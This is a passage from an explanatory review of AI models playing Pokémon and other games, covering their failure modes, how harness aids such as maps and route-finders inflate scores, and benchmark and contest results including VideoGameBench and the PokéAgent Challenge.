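Other failures began with a factual error about the game. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in return for a drink from a vending machine, but in the 2004 remakes the guard wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in Blue. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed up the two versions and spent many hours looking for the Tea. For the second run, Zhang told the model to play as if it had never seen the game. That seems to have prevented some of these mix-ups, though according to Google's report it may also have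 kept the model from using correct knowledge.

Gemini 3 Pro got into a loop in Crystal through a much smaller mistake. It assumed that the left and right buttons tuned the in-game radio, when the correct buttons were up and down, and acted on that assumption for hours without testing it, Quantum Zeitgeist reports. A person would probably have tried all four buttons within a minute. Long contexts may also have contributed to Gemini 2.5 Pro's loops. Once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans, even though its context window could hold a million. *Gemini 2.5* calls this observation anecdotal.

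A false belief does more damage once the model has written it down, as the small model in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* did. With Gemini, the same error could get into both the list of goals and the summaries, and each then seemed to confirm the other. Google's report calls this "context poisoning". For example, when a guard blocked a house, the model planned to walk in and out of the entrance to try to get the guard to move.

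Newer models still have such lapses. *GameBoyWorlds*, a set of tests published in September 2026, describes an agent running on Gemini 3.6 Flash that kept trying to choose its first Pokémon although it already had one.

The best-known failure is what *Gemini 2.5* calls "panic". When the team was low on health or had nearly used up its moves, the model kept repeating in its reasoning that it had to heal or escape. Its play seemed to get worse at the same time. In some stretches it stopped using its path-finding tool, and viewers learned to recognise the pattern. The repetition may have caused the bad play, or both may have resulted from the team being in trouble. A team is usually weak deep inside a dungeon, where play is hardest anyway, and Google offers no comparison with equally difficult stretches in which the team was healthy.

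The same report describes how Gemini got itself out of a trap. On a sloping road that pushes the player south, it landed on a tile that it could leave only by pressing buttons faster than Zhang's harness allowed. It spent four hours trying to walk out, dig out and use an escape item before it escaped with Fly, a move for travelling between towns. Ordinary players never get trapped there, so Gemini could not have found the answer in a walkthrough. Fly's effect is common knowledge, but applying it here took some reasoning, and one example is enough to show that the model could do it.

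None of these accounts records how often each failure occurred, and a week stuck in one building gets far more attention than a week of smooth play. So the accounts can't show whether Gemini fixates more easily than Claude, or what share of wasted steps comes from vision errors rather than memory errors.

### Better notes and better eyes

In its post on harness design, Anthropic compares notes that two Claude models had written after 14,000 steps. Sonnet 3.5, still in the second town, had two nearly identical files about caterpillar Pokémon. In one, it had written that Weedle is poisonous and Caterpie isn't, and called this crucial. The distinction is correct, but it didn't help the model find its way out of town.

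Opus 4.6, by then three badges into the game, had sorted its files into folders. In a file of lessons, it had written that the bag holds 20 items, so it should throw some away before entering a dungeon. It had also noted that a maze of spinning tiles leads to different places depending on where the player enters, and that all the entrances are worth trying. It had recorded one wall as solid along its whole length, with coordinates and the step at which it had checked.

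An entry like that can stop a model from testing the same wall for days, but it could ruin a run if it were wrong. "All movement directions fail" was also a conclusion about walls, but the entry in Opus 4.6's file is safer because it is limited to one wall and records when the model checked it, so the model can check again.

Anthropic picked this example to support its advice on building agents. The same post has a better-controlled result from BrowseComp, which tests searching the web for hard-to-find information. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much room for compaction it had. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%, so the harness can't explain the gain. Some of it may come from better searching, but Sonnet 4.5's flat score suggests that more room for summaries only helps a model that is good at choosing what to put in them.

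The streams provide examples of the same skill. On its first trip through the Safari Zone, Opus 4.5 left behind an item that it needed to get Strength, the move for pushing boulders. It found this out only much later, but then used its notes to go straight back to the right place. Opus 4.6 was less careful with its notes. It wrote down what the switches in Victory Road looked like, which helped it with later puzzles, but then deleted the description while tidying its files.

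Vision improved as well. In early 2025, models had trouble telling which ball on Professor Oak's table held which Pokémon and sometimes took the wrong one. Opus 4.5 had no trouble with this, but it still treated fights with other trainers as random events, when in fact walking in front of a trainer starts one. Opus 4.7 could use this rule to avoid trainers it recognized on the screen.

### Fable 5 and the runs since

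In its June 2026 launch announcement for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said the model had finished FireRed from screenshots alone, without maps, navigation aids or game-state data. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with extra tools. The announcement included a time-lapse video of the full run.

If the run happened as described, it proves that a language model can finish a Pokémon game without the help that all the earlier winners had. One success is enough to prove this, however many attempts came before it. But Anthropic did not publish the harness or report the number of actions, the cost or the number of attempts, so we can't judge how reliable or efficient Fable 5 is. The same video could come from a model that succeeds every time or only once in twenty tries. Hu's independent run supports the claim only as far as the first badge.

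A later run of Red had a different kind of help, from a second AI model. In September 2026, *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reported that Jev finished the game in under a week. Jev is not a language model. It picks from a list of choices, so it doesn't have to work out its own options. Claude Opus 5 coached it when it reached a dead end. Language models lost most of their time at dead ends, so the result can't show that Jev plans better than they do. It suggests that a simpler program can handle much of the routine play if a language model helps when it gets stuck.

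Simply reaching an early milestone no longer separates the best models. *SpeedrunBench* (2026), published in October, had four models play Pokémon Blue to the first badge and counted the frames that the game displayed on the way. The open-weight model Kimi K3 stalled in the opening errands. The other three all won the badge, at very different speeds:

| Player | Frames to the first badge | Compared with the record |
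|---|---|---|
| Human world record | about 40,435 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 4.0 times as many |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 7.0 times as many |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 11.8 times as many |

A Game Boy shows about 60 frames per second, so Opus 5 needed about 45 minutes of game time and the record holder 11. The record is a demanding comparison because its holder has practised the route until hardly a step is wasted, and an ordinary player would take longer.

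Developers have also moved on to other games. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the run cost $571 in tokens. Portal is a puzzle game set in three-dimensional rooms. In October 2026, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* reported that a group of agents had killed the dragon at the end of the building and survival game. The agents wrote programs to control their characters and had no instructions about the game, no ready-made tools and no route. This is again a single run, but it is much better documented than Fable 5's. The researchers recorded all 2,783 programs, every chat message between the agents and the full server log, which shows the win 27 hours and 14 minutes after the first program.

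## Maps, screen labels and other help: how much of the score belongs to the model

In most Pokémon runs, a programmer wrote the model's tools beforehand, whereas the agents that beat Minecraft had to write their own. When a model gets through a cave in Pokémon, some of the credit may therefore belong to the programmer who gave it a map. How much credit depends on which of the player's tasks the harness handles.

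| Help with | Examples | What the player no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Grid coordinates, coloured tiles, the name of the current town | Recognise what is on the screen |
| Navigation | Text maps, route-finding tools | Picture the area and find a way through it |
| Memory | Notes, summaries, labels pinned to places | Keep track of what has already happened |
| Judgement | A second model that criticises the first | Notice that a plan isn't working |
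| Knowledge | Walkthroughs, lists of goals | Find out what to do next |

Memory is a special case, because a language model can't play a long game unless the harness stores something for it. The important difference is who decides what to store. A model has to judge what will be useful later if it writes its own notes, but not if the harness records every visited tile for it.

One tool can do several of these jobs. If the harness fills in a map from the game's memory as the character explores, the model no longer has to recognise walls or remember where it has been, and only has to work out the route. If the harness also has a route-finder, the model only has to name a destination, and a list of goals can supply that too.

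### Claude's stream and Gemini's, April 2025

In April 2025, Julian Bradshaw compared the setups that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were using to play Pokémon. Bradshaw, a blogger who followed both models' streams, concluded that their progress and action counts couldn't show which model was better. Gemini seemed far better because it was nearly twice as far into the game after about 68,000 actions, while Claude had taken about 215,000 in its current run.

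Claude saw a screenshot with a coordinate grid drawn over it. Gemini's screenshot had more detailed text labels, and Gemini also received a small text map. Bradshaw considered this a significant advantage for Gemini because both models read the game's graphics badly, and thought poor vision might be their main limitation.

Claude could name a tile on the screen and have a tool walk the character there, whereas Gemini mostly navigated by itself. From 14 April, Gemini could also ask a second instance of itself to plan a route. That instance had instructions to simulate a breadth-first search, an algorithm that checks every tile one step away, then every tile two steps away, and so on until it reaches the target. It did this by reasoning, without running code.

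Bradshaw thought Claude's tool was arguably the better one, but a reader disagreed, pointing out that it only reached tiles on the screen, so Claude still had to work out how to get around a long wall. Gemini's helper could plan a route halfway across a map, provided Gemini had already explored the tiles. The reader has the stronger case, because long detours were where both models lost so much time.

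The action counts also had problems. Gemini's counter wasn't running for roughly the first 48 hours of the stream, so 68,000 was too low by an unknown amount. Claude's total included almost three weeks of being stuck. Claude had obtained its latest important item, the move Flash, at about 118,000 actions. If we count Claude's actions only up to that point, Gemini had used a little over half as many, instead of a third. Zhang was also still changing Gemini's harness while Gemini played.

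Luck also affected the results. Gemini failed in the Safari Zone because its bag was too full to accept an item it needed. The time Claude took to cross Mt. Moon varied widely between attempts. Bradshaw estimated that a rigorous comparison would require at least ten full playthroughs, which might take a year, and new models would be out by then.

### Three models on one harness

An anonymous friend of Bradshaw's removed the biggest of these differences by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on the same harness, an extended version of a basic one that Hershey had published. According to *Research Notes*, the friend was not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude on this harness. A single tree that Gemini could see and Claude couldn't might even explain Gemini's lead on the streams, though the friend hadn't tested whether Gemini could see it.

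The notes are informal, cover only the opening areas and contain no repeated measurements, but they are still useful because the friend added the aids gradually and recorded what changed. Claude had been bad at using the walking tool because it couldn't tell which tile was which, and adding coordinates to the screenshot fixed this. Colouring impassable tiles red and passable ones cyan also helped, and the friend came to see it as necessary. Even so, the models kept trying to walk through red squares. In the first room of the game, they typically headed for a bed or a plant that they had confidently misidentified as the staircase, then wandered for 50 to 70 actions before finding the real one by chance.

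A line of text naming the current town was surprisingly important. When it was missing, the models made up a location and acted on it. Even when they had the line, they sometimes reasoned that it must be wrong, and they stopped only when the prompt sternly stated that it came straight from the game's memory. Trouble reading the screen can't explain why they rejected the line, since it gave them the right answer in plain text.

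The memory aids had mixed results. Once Claude could label places, it stopped forgetting where the Pokémon Center was, but a wrong label could distract it for hundreds of actions. Marking visited tiles in blue did little to make it explore new areas until the prompt mentioned a "depth-first search", which means following one path to its end before returning to the last junction. Claude then searched Viridian Forest sensibly, but lost confidence just short of the exit. Maps that the models drew for themselves in text characters probably did more harm than good.

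Whenever the harness summarised the history, it also called a second model to act as a critic. The critic often got the player out of a loop, but occasionally it repeated a false claim from the player. Any critic that learns about the game mainly from the player's account has this weakness.

Even on this one harness, the three models received input in different formats. Claude worked well with text and a screenshot returned as the result of its button press. Gemini needed the text joined into one long string to process the screenshot consistently. OpenAI's o3 didn't reliably read the results, so the friend sent them as a new user message. A harness that treats every model the same way may therefore suit one better than the others.

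### Switching the help on and off

*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) varied the help more systematically, in 12 video games. All the models it tested are now old. Its Pokémon Red task has 12 milestones and ends at the first gym. The harness describes the location, team, bag and on-screen text in words, and offers high-level tools as well as single button presses.

For five of the games, the text description contained only information visible on the screen, so the researchers could give a model the same facts as text, a picture, or both. The input format had the largest effect in Stardew Valley, a farming game. Three human novices averaged 69.8% of the maximum score.

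| Model | Text only | Screenshot only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.4 | 0.0 | 41.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.2 | 7.6 | 60.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6 | 0.0 | 49.8 |

GPT-4o did better than the novices when it could read a description of the farm, but it earned nothing when it had to work from images. A reader who saw only the middle column would conclude that it was very bad at planning a harvest. The pattern didn't hold in the fighting game Street Fighter III, where Claude's average was higher with images, though its results varied a good deal between runs.

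In Pokémon Red, the text included facts that aren't on the screen, so the researchers didn't test screenshots alone. Adding screenshots to the text made little difference. Gemini stayed at 83.3%, GPT-4o went from 38.9% to 41.7%, and Claude rose from 63.9% to 72.2%, which could be chance because its text-only runs varied so much. Gemini's score is close to the novices' 86.1%, but Gemini played from a written description of the game.

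Park and colleagues also tested two aids to the model's judgement. In one, the model criticises its last action, and in the other it plans its next subtask. In Pokémon Red, GPT-4o scored 33.3% with neither aid and 38.9% with both. That gain of 5.6 points is less than the 8.3 points a single milestone is worth. The average and spread with both aids fit three runs in which two reached four milestones and one reached six.

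Elsewhere the effects were large and hard to predict. In the courtroom game Ace Attorney, self-criticism raised GPT-4o's score from 49.9% to 85.3%, and adding the planning step lowered it to 52.8%. For the main ranking, every model used the setup that had worked best for GPT-4o in that game. Other models might have done better with a different setup, so the ranking probably favors GPT-4o.

### A finished game for $1.65

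The Jev run of September 2026 shows how far help can go. Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, finished Pokémon Red in 16,150 decisions at a cost of $1.65. That is fewer decisions than o3 needed, and about a fortieth of what Hu paid to get Fable 5 to its first badge. (The sum probably leaves out the coaching by Claude Opus 5 that Downing describes.)

Besides listing Jev's choices, the harness supplied game-state data, found the routes and set the goals in advance, so Jev did not have to see, navigate or decide what to aim for. When Jev had to choose raw button presses instead, it couldn't leave the first town. Yet a ranking by number of actions would put Jev ahead of o3.

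The developer, Mathiesen, is open about the help. In *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, Professor Oak explains that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". The line leads into an advertisement for Mathiesen's company, Frigade, which sells an assistant that guides people through software.

Jev can be given the facts and still use them badly. In *Jev is the 🐠 at the poker table*, backnotprop (2026) gave it poker decisions after a program had worked out the odds and the strength of its hand. In one hand, Jev held a straight and was told the opponent's exact cards, which made a flush and beat it. Five times out of five, Jev answered that it was ahead and bet everything it had. This is only one hand in another game, but it makes it less likely that Jev's judgement was mainly responsible for the result of the Pokémon run.

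To measure how much Jev contributed, testers could run a control that keeps the same harness but picks among the same options at random. Since a player can undo most mistakes in Pokémon, random choices from a good enough list might also finish the game. Jev's contribution would then be how many fewer decisions it needed than random choice did. Testers could run the same control on any language model that has a route-finder and a list of goals.

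### When help is fair

A serious argument for giving language models help is that someone who wants to know whether a model can carry out a week's work probably doesn't care whether it can read the graphics of a 1996 handheld game. *Research Notes* therefore counts help as fair if it makes up for abilities the model clearly isn't built to have, such as good vision and long-term memory, and leaves most of the reasoning and decisions to the model.

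That rule is hard to apply. Long-term memory is one of the things Pokémon is supposed to test. The author also told Claude to place a label whenever it went through a door, because it didn't otherwise realise that doors were important, and asked readers whether this was fair. The label is a memory aid, but the instruction replaces Claude's own judgement about what is worth remembering.

Bradshaw took the stricter view that Pokémon is a good test only if language models can manage mostly on their own, without specialised tools. One reader thought the streams were more a test of a single programmer's ability to build harnesses than of the model. This worry has some support, because programmers watch where the model gets stuck and add a tool for that spot, as Zhang did when Gemini couldn't solve the maze in the Rocket Hideout. After enough of these additions, the programmer has solved many of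 the problems that the model was meant to solve.

Whether an aid is fair depends on what the score is meant to measure. Labelled tiles only slightly weaken a claim about planning, but they rule out any claim that the model can play from the screen. A route-finder makes the score useless as evidence of spatial reasoning. A preset list of goals undermines almost any claim about long-range planning, because the person who wrote the list has done most of the planning. The case for giving the best models labelled tiles has weakened now that Fable 5 has finished FireRed without them.

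A company that buys an agent gets the harness along with the model, and may reasonably want a score for the two together. That score can be very different from the model's own. Linford (2026), in *Nvidia's open harness moves the frontier to everyone*, reports that a custom harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% on the public part of a puzzle-game test. This is a good reason to buy the harness, but it doesn't mean the model has become better at puzzles.

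### Games without pictures

Another way to deal with poor vision is to choose text-only games. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 text adventures that Infocom published, mostly in the 1980s. The player reads a description of a place, types a command and reads what happens. A game can take a person more than 30 hours. According to the Center for AI Safety's *TextQuests* page, models get no external tools, so that the test measures what they can work out for themselves.

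Hugging Face's article *TextQuests* (2025) introduces a test in which each model plays once without help and once with the game's official hints, for at most 500 steps. The harness keeps the whole history, so no facts are lost in summaries. Of the five kinds of help, only knowledge changes between the two conditions. A model's score is its percentage progress, averaged over the games.

| Model | Without hints | With hints |
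|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 71.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2 | 61.4 |
| o3 | 30.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 |

These scores date from 2025 and all five models have successors, but the effect of the hints is still informative. Most models got about twice as far with them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 2.6 times as far, which took it from well behind o3 to level with it. Gemini was evidently much worse than o3 at working out what to do, but about as good at doing it once told. A test that always included the hints would not have shown that difference.

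Even with hints, no model got much beyond 70%. The 500-step limit may account for part of the shortfall, since these games take hundreds of precise actions. But the models also made mistakes similar to those seen in Pokémon. In Wishbringer, most of them climbed a cliff and then couldn't get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions in their own history. In Zork I, they misremembered where they had dropped a matchbook. They also repeated old actions more and more as the history grew, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had in Pokémon.

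So at least some of the trouble models had with navigation in 2025 had nothing to do with vision. Vision may still have mattered in Pokémon, though. A text adventure never shows the player a map, so the player has to build one from descriptions alone, which may be harder than crossing a screen one can see properly.

### What to publish with a score

Nobody can look at a finished run and work out what share of it belongs to the model. The best way to find out is to repeat the run with one aid removed, or with another model in the same harness. When that costs too much, testers can at least publish enough for readers to judge what the model had to do for itself:

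- all the information the model received besides the screenshot, and whether a person could have seen it on the screen;
- every tool and how far it reaches, since "a navigation tool" could mean Claude's, which stops at the edge of the screen, or Gemini's, which doesn't;
- the full prompt, including any advice or goals written for this particular game;
- any other model that gave advice, and every change or human intervention during the run, with its date;
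- what counts as one action;
- which model the developers used when they built the harness, and what they changed for the others.

Publishing the code, as Hu did, covers most of this list. The list should also include memory settings, which Epoch AI gives for its board-game test. Its harness compacts the history at 250,000 tokens, except for Claude Fable models, which have a higher limit because they were the only ones to benefit significantly from it. Epoch AI also discloses that it used to run each model at two settings and keep the better result, and that these older scores are still on its leaderboard. This practice tends to raise scores, so readers can allow for a small advantage to the older models.

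Having one organisation run all the models removes many differences. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* gives this as the reason the scores on its public dashboard are comparable. But a shared setup can still favour one model, and a time limit can easily do so unnoticed.

Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) describes such a case from programming. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 11.4 percentage points below its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, in the same harness. It ran out of time on 49% of its attempts, against 29% for the older model, and the prompt didn't mention a time limit. Anyone who saw only the overall scores would have had no reason to suspect that timeouts were involved. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one scored 7 points higher, though leaving out the other tasks may favour it, because its slow attempts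 no longer count against it.

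## Playing against the clock: the PokéAgent contest and VideoGameBench

In an action game, the enemies keep moving while the model thinks, so its answer may fit a situation that has already passed. A programming task can also have a time limit, but the code doesn't change while the model thinks. *The World Won't Wait* (2026), which tests agents on 180 tasks in six types of game, uses the term "action age" for the time between an observation and the moment the resulting action takes effect. At a Game Boy's 60 frames per second, a model that needs five seconds per decision jumps 300 frames after it saw the enemy, so even a good plan fails.

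A slow model also plays a harder game than a fast one, because its position gets worse while it computes each move. *GameWorld* (2026), a set of 34 browser games, can pause the game during each decision so that all models face the same game regardless of their speed.

Pokémon mostly avoids the problem even when the emulator isn't paused. A battle menu stays open until the player picks a move, and the hero stands still until the player presses a button. Townspeople wander and may block a path, but little else changes. According to Karten and colleagues, the public streams of Claude, Gemini and GPT freeze the emulator between actions anyway.

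In a turn-based game, an agent that takes *n* actions, with an average thinking time *d* and playing time *g* for each, finishes in *n*(*d* + *g*). Slower thinking increases *d* but barely changes *n* or *g*, so a tester can measure thinking and playing separately. That doesn't work in an action game, where a late jump loses a life and forces another attempt, so *n* rises with *d*. Subtracting the thinking time afterwards doesn't show how well the agent would have played with more time. To find out, the tester has to run the game again and pause it while the agent thinks.

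### VideoGameBench, live and paused

Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) did this with seven models in *VideoGameBench*. (Alex Zhang is not the Joel Zhang who runs the Gemini stream.) Their test has ten games, mostly from the 1990s. Seven are public: the shooter Doom II, the platform game Kirby's Dream Land, the adventure Link's Awakening, the racing game The Need for Speed, the strategy game Civilization, the puzzle game The Incredible Machine, and Pokémon Crystal. The last three of these don't require quick reactions. The three secret games run on a private server, so developers can't prepare an agent for them.

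The model receives raw screenshots, a description of the goal and controls, and its own notes. To measure progress, the researchers took checkpoint images from walkthrough videos and used a program to find matching frames in the model's game. Each checkpoint's score depends on how far into the video it appears. In Crystal, getting the first Pokémon counts as 0.93% progress and beating the first gym leader as 8.85%.

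Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet shared first place on the full VideoGameBench with 0.48%. Both scored 1.6% on the paused version, VideoGameBench Lite. In each version, the only checkpoint they reached was the same one in Kirby, which gave them 4.8% for that game. Their Lite scores were higher because Lite averages results over three games instead of ten, not because of the pause.

The researchers also made finer estimates by finding the furthest point of each run in the walkthrough video. Averaging these estimates over the three games that appear in both versions gives a fairer comparison.

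| Model | Live, % of game completed | Paused, % of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.03 | 2.15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.02 | 2.07 |
| GPT-4o | 1.22 | 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 1.22 | 1.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.96 | 1.22 |

Llama 4 got exactly as far in all three games with the pause as without it. Only GPT-4o's gain comes close to the considerable improvement that Zhang and colleagues report for every model, and almost all of that gain comes from Kirby.

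GPT-4o's gain may not be due to the pause either, because the two versions differ in other ways. In the live version of Kirby, the model could send a list of button presses lasting about a quarter of a second each. In the paused version, it chose one press or combination at a time and held it for half a second. In Doom II, the paused version showed the model five recent frames instead of one. Each model also played each game only once. When Gemini repeated the live version of Kirby five times, it reached the checkpoint in four of the runs, so a single run could have missed it by chance.

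The small gap doesn't show that slowness was harmless, because a pause can't help a model that would fail anyway, and these models were failing at very basic things. In Link's Awakening, all of them noticed that the door was at the bottom of the first room, then kept pressing "down" wherever the hero stood. The researchers also built three simple practice games with no enemies. Gemini and Claude could click on ten circles in a row, but Gemini solved only five of ten small mazes and Claude solved eight. Neither completed more than one of ten tasks that involved dragging a marker along a line.

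A person managed all three practice games through the same interface. The researchers also passed the first checkpoints of Kirby and Doom II while seeing one frame at a time, with a delay of at least half a second. This shows that the screenshots contain enough information and that the controls work, but not that a person could cope with the delay of several seconds that the models faced.

The turn-based games are better evidence that speed wasn't the main obstacle. GPT-4o got its first Pokémon in Crystal, and no model reached any other checkpoint in the three games. But the prompt for Crystal mistakenly described the opening of Red, where the player starts in Pallet Town and chooses between Bulbasaur, Charmander and Squirtle. Crystal starts in a different town with three different Pokémon, so a model relying on the prompt would have looked for the wrong things from the first screen.

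The stopping rules were also strict. To save money, the researchers ended a run if the screen stayed the same for 100 steps or if the model spent $30 (about 2,000 steps) without reaching a new checkpoint. The same rule would have stopped Claude Opus 4.5 in Silph Co. long before it found the key card.

Every model scored zero on all three secret games. Since the models also scored close to zero on the public ones, the comparison can't show whether familiar games are easier.

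### Pausing the game for 2026 models

These scores are from early 2025 models. Newer models score high enough on some tests that pausing makes a visible difference. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) compared live and paused play for GPT-6 Luna. Even with the pause, Luna solved only 29.8% of the real-time tasks, so slow responses can't explain most of its failures.

The same experiment makes the gap between live and paused scores harder to interpret. It included tasks that don't require acting in real time. In those that still involve following changes over time, pausing raised Luna's pass rate from 20.4% to 31.4%. In those without such changes, the rate rose from 45.2% to 52.7%, which could be chance. The researchers conclude that models have trouble making sense of a changing scene even when they needn't act quickly. Pausing a game makes it easier to understand as well as slower, and the gap combines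 the two effects.

*OmniGameArena* (2026) deals with this by pausing the game while the model chooses an action, then running the game for as long as the model took before the action takes effect. In one two-player game, GPT-5.5 took about 16 seconds per decision, while the others took four to seven. It still had the highest average win rate when playing first, 60%, so its choices were evidently good enough to make up for the delay. GPT-5.4 had the lowest, 7%. The delays left each player time for only about 18 actions per game instead of about 42, and many games ended in draws.

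*AutoPILOT* (2026) tests GPT-6.1 Sol on games that differ in what happens to an idle player. In the hostile ones, an idle player loses health, a life or the whole attempt. The researchers run each game both live and paused while the model thinks, and use the drop in score to measure how much the model's slowness hurts its play. By that measure, Pokémon would be near the harmless end, since an idle player loses little except time.

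### The race to the first gym

The PokéAgent Challenge made time the main score in a game where players can mostly take as long as they like. It ran in the second half of 2025 as a contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. More than 100 teams took part in its two tracks, one for completing the opening part of Pokémon Emerald quickly and one for battles between agents.

The speedrunning track's 15 milestones ran from Littleroot Town to a win over Roxanne, the first gym leader, with the emulator running throughout. Agents received the picture and some game-state data, including the species, levels and health of their team. The data didn't include items, known moves, moving obstacles or the state of puzzles. Karten and colleagues ranked entries by the share of milestones reached, then by time, and used the number of actions to break ties. They ended the track at the first gym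 to keep the contest affordable.

Of the 22 teams with valid entries, six finished. The table sets four of them beside the two human times.

| Player | Place | Time | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | – | 18:00 | – |
| Heatz | 1 | 40:13 | Neural networks trained with help from a language model |
| Hamburg PokéRunners | 2 | 1:14:43 | Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning |
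| Average human players | – | 1:22:05 | – |
| Anthonys | 3 | 1:29:17 | Language model with a route-finder |
| Deepest | 5 | 2:04:29 | Gemini 2.5 Flash with a guidebook and tools |

Heatz's 1,608 actions took 1.5 seconds each on average, and Deepest's 649 took 11.5. The organisers gave Deepest a prize for efficiency.

Deepest's advantage in making fewer decisions is smaller than it looks, though, because one action could contain many button presses. The fastest human needed 18 minutes of play. Unless Deepest played faster than that, its 649 actions covered an average of at least 1.7 seconds of play each, while Heatz's averaged 1.5 seconds, including computing time. Deepest must therefore have done more per action, probably because its route-finder could send all the button presses for a walk at once.

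The teams also had different kinds of help. Anthonys's program read the walkable tiles from the game's memory and calculated routes with A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. Deepest's route-finder could use only tiles the agent had already seen, but the model had a guidebook with the place to meet the rival, pictures of the buildings it had to find, and an instruction to choose Mudkip, a water Pokémon with an advantage against Roxanne's rock types. Deepest's model could also switch between a limit of 512 tokens of reasoning for ordinary walking and 2,048 for difficult decisions, which worked well under a clock.

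### Five language models and a stopwatch

The organisers also tested language models on their own harness. A central model plans a route and can call on other instances to fight battles, solve gym puzzles or work out why the agent is stuck. One instance checks that the agent has completed each goal before it moves on. The organisers tried giving the agent a Pokémon wiki too, but left it out because the agent sometimes found contradictory advice or applied tips for another version of the game.

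With this harness, Gemini 3 Flash finished in about 2 hours and 24 minutes on average, the fastest of the five models but 1.8 times as long as average human players took. GPT-5.2 was slower than the Gemini models and faster than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet's runs ranged from 6 hours and 25 minutes to 20 hours and 45 minutes, even with the same harness and route.

Karten and colleagues then gave the game to Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, harnesses that let a model write and edit software. All three received the picture, map, team and bag, along with tools for pressing buttons and finding routes. Over thousands of decisions, the agents still often made wrong assumptions about what they had already done and couldn't work out where they were in the sequence of goals. The same models succeeded with the organisers' harness, so at least some of the failure came from how the coding harnesses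 handled memory and plans.

Without a harness, the models completed almost none of the route. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed and got stuck in conversations. In March 2026 the paper called a harness, meaning software for perception, memory, planning and action, "a prerequisite for any progress". This finding was out of date by June, when Claude Fable 5 finished FireRed playing from vision only. Hu's replication shows how minimal a harness can now be, but Hu's emulator seems to have paused between inputs, so it is unclear how fast Fable 5 would be in a race like this one.

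### Sixty seconds per move

The battling track used Pokémon Showdown, an online simulator where people fight battles without playing through the game. Both players choose their moves at the same time, and neither knows the other's full team at the start. A player has about nine options per turn, and a battle lasts roughly 20 to 100 turns. The contest used rules from the first and ninth generations of the games. The ninth-generation rules allow many more teams and situations.

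The organisers ranked the agents mainly with a Bradley–Terry model. This gives every agent a strength, and estimates the chance that agent A beats agent B as A's strength divided by the sum of both. An agent three times as strong as its opponent should win 75% of their battles. The model uses all of an agent's battles, whereas the better-known Elo rating changes after each battle and so depends more on recent results. A third measure, GXE, estimates how often an agent would beat an opponent picked at random.

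Under each set of rules, the top two teams by Elo and the next six by Bradley–Terry advanced from a two-week qualifying stage of about 35,000 battles. Elo gave teams with a poor start a chance to catch up. Each final went to the first agent to win 50 battles. PA-Agent beat 4thLesson 50–28 under the old rules, and FoulPlay beat Team Q 50–14 under the new ones. The long format was justified because, when the organisers compared rating methods on more than 1.6 million matches, the methods agreed on the top three agents but often disagreed from fourth place down.

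Language models were at a disadvantage because the simulator's usual timers allow 60 to 90 seconds per turn, which was too short for many of them. Some agents switched to a simpler method when time was running out, and others lost on time. A small Qwen model used up its turns recalculating damage and checking whether water beats fire.

After the contest, the organisers opened a separate leaderboard with almost unlimited time. Its first results show how differently the models use it.

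| Model | Rank of 14 | Tokens written per turn | Cost per battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 54 | $0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4,270 | $1.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 76 | $0.02 |
| GLM-5 | 4 | 960 | $0.07 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10 | 6,218 | $0.12 |

Assuming a speed of 70 tokens per second, GPT-5.2 would need about a minute for an average turn and MiniMax almost a minute and a half. Under the usual timers, both would have constantly risked running out of time. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have answered in about a second, and it still came first when time hardly mattered. The token counts may leave out reasoning that the provider doesn't show. So the extra time keeps slow models from timing out, but thinking longer doesn't guarantee a higher rank.

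The lower ranks are less certain. Dividing each model's total bill by its cost per battle suggests that GPT-5.2 played about 130 battles and MiniMax only 11. In the contest itself, the organisers trusted an agent's Bradley–Terry rating only after it had played at least 250 battles.

A harness made a large difference here too. Gemma3-1B, a very small language model, had a GXE of 29% against other language models when it chose moves by itself. It reached 53% with a harness that searches a few moves ahead and has the model judge the resulting positions. Gemini 3 Flash scored 71% without that harness.

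### Why specialist systems won both tracks

Trained networks took the first two places in the race, and all the leading entries in the battles used reinforcement learning or search. Karten and colleagues say this is because Pokémon requires exact calculation, for example of probabilities and routes, which language models can't do reliably from a prompt. FoulPlay fits this explanation, since it does more arithmetic than any language model does in a minute of writing. It examines promising lines of play ten or more turns ahead, and keeps the number of possibilities manageable by grouping damage results that have the same practical effect, such as a knockout. It also works out hidden facts about the opponent's team from the damage and the order of moves.

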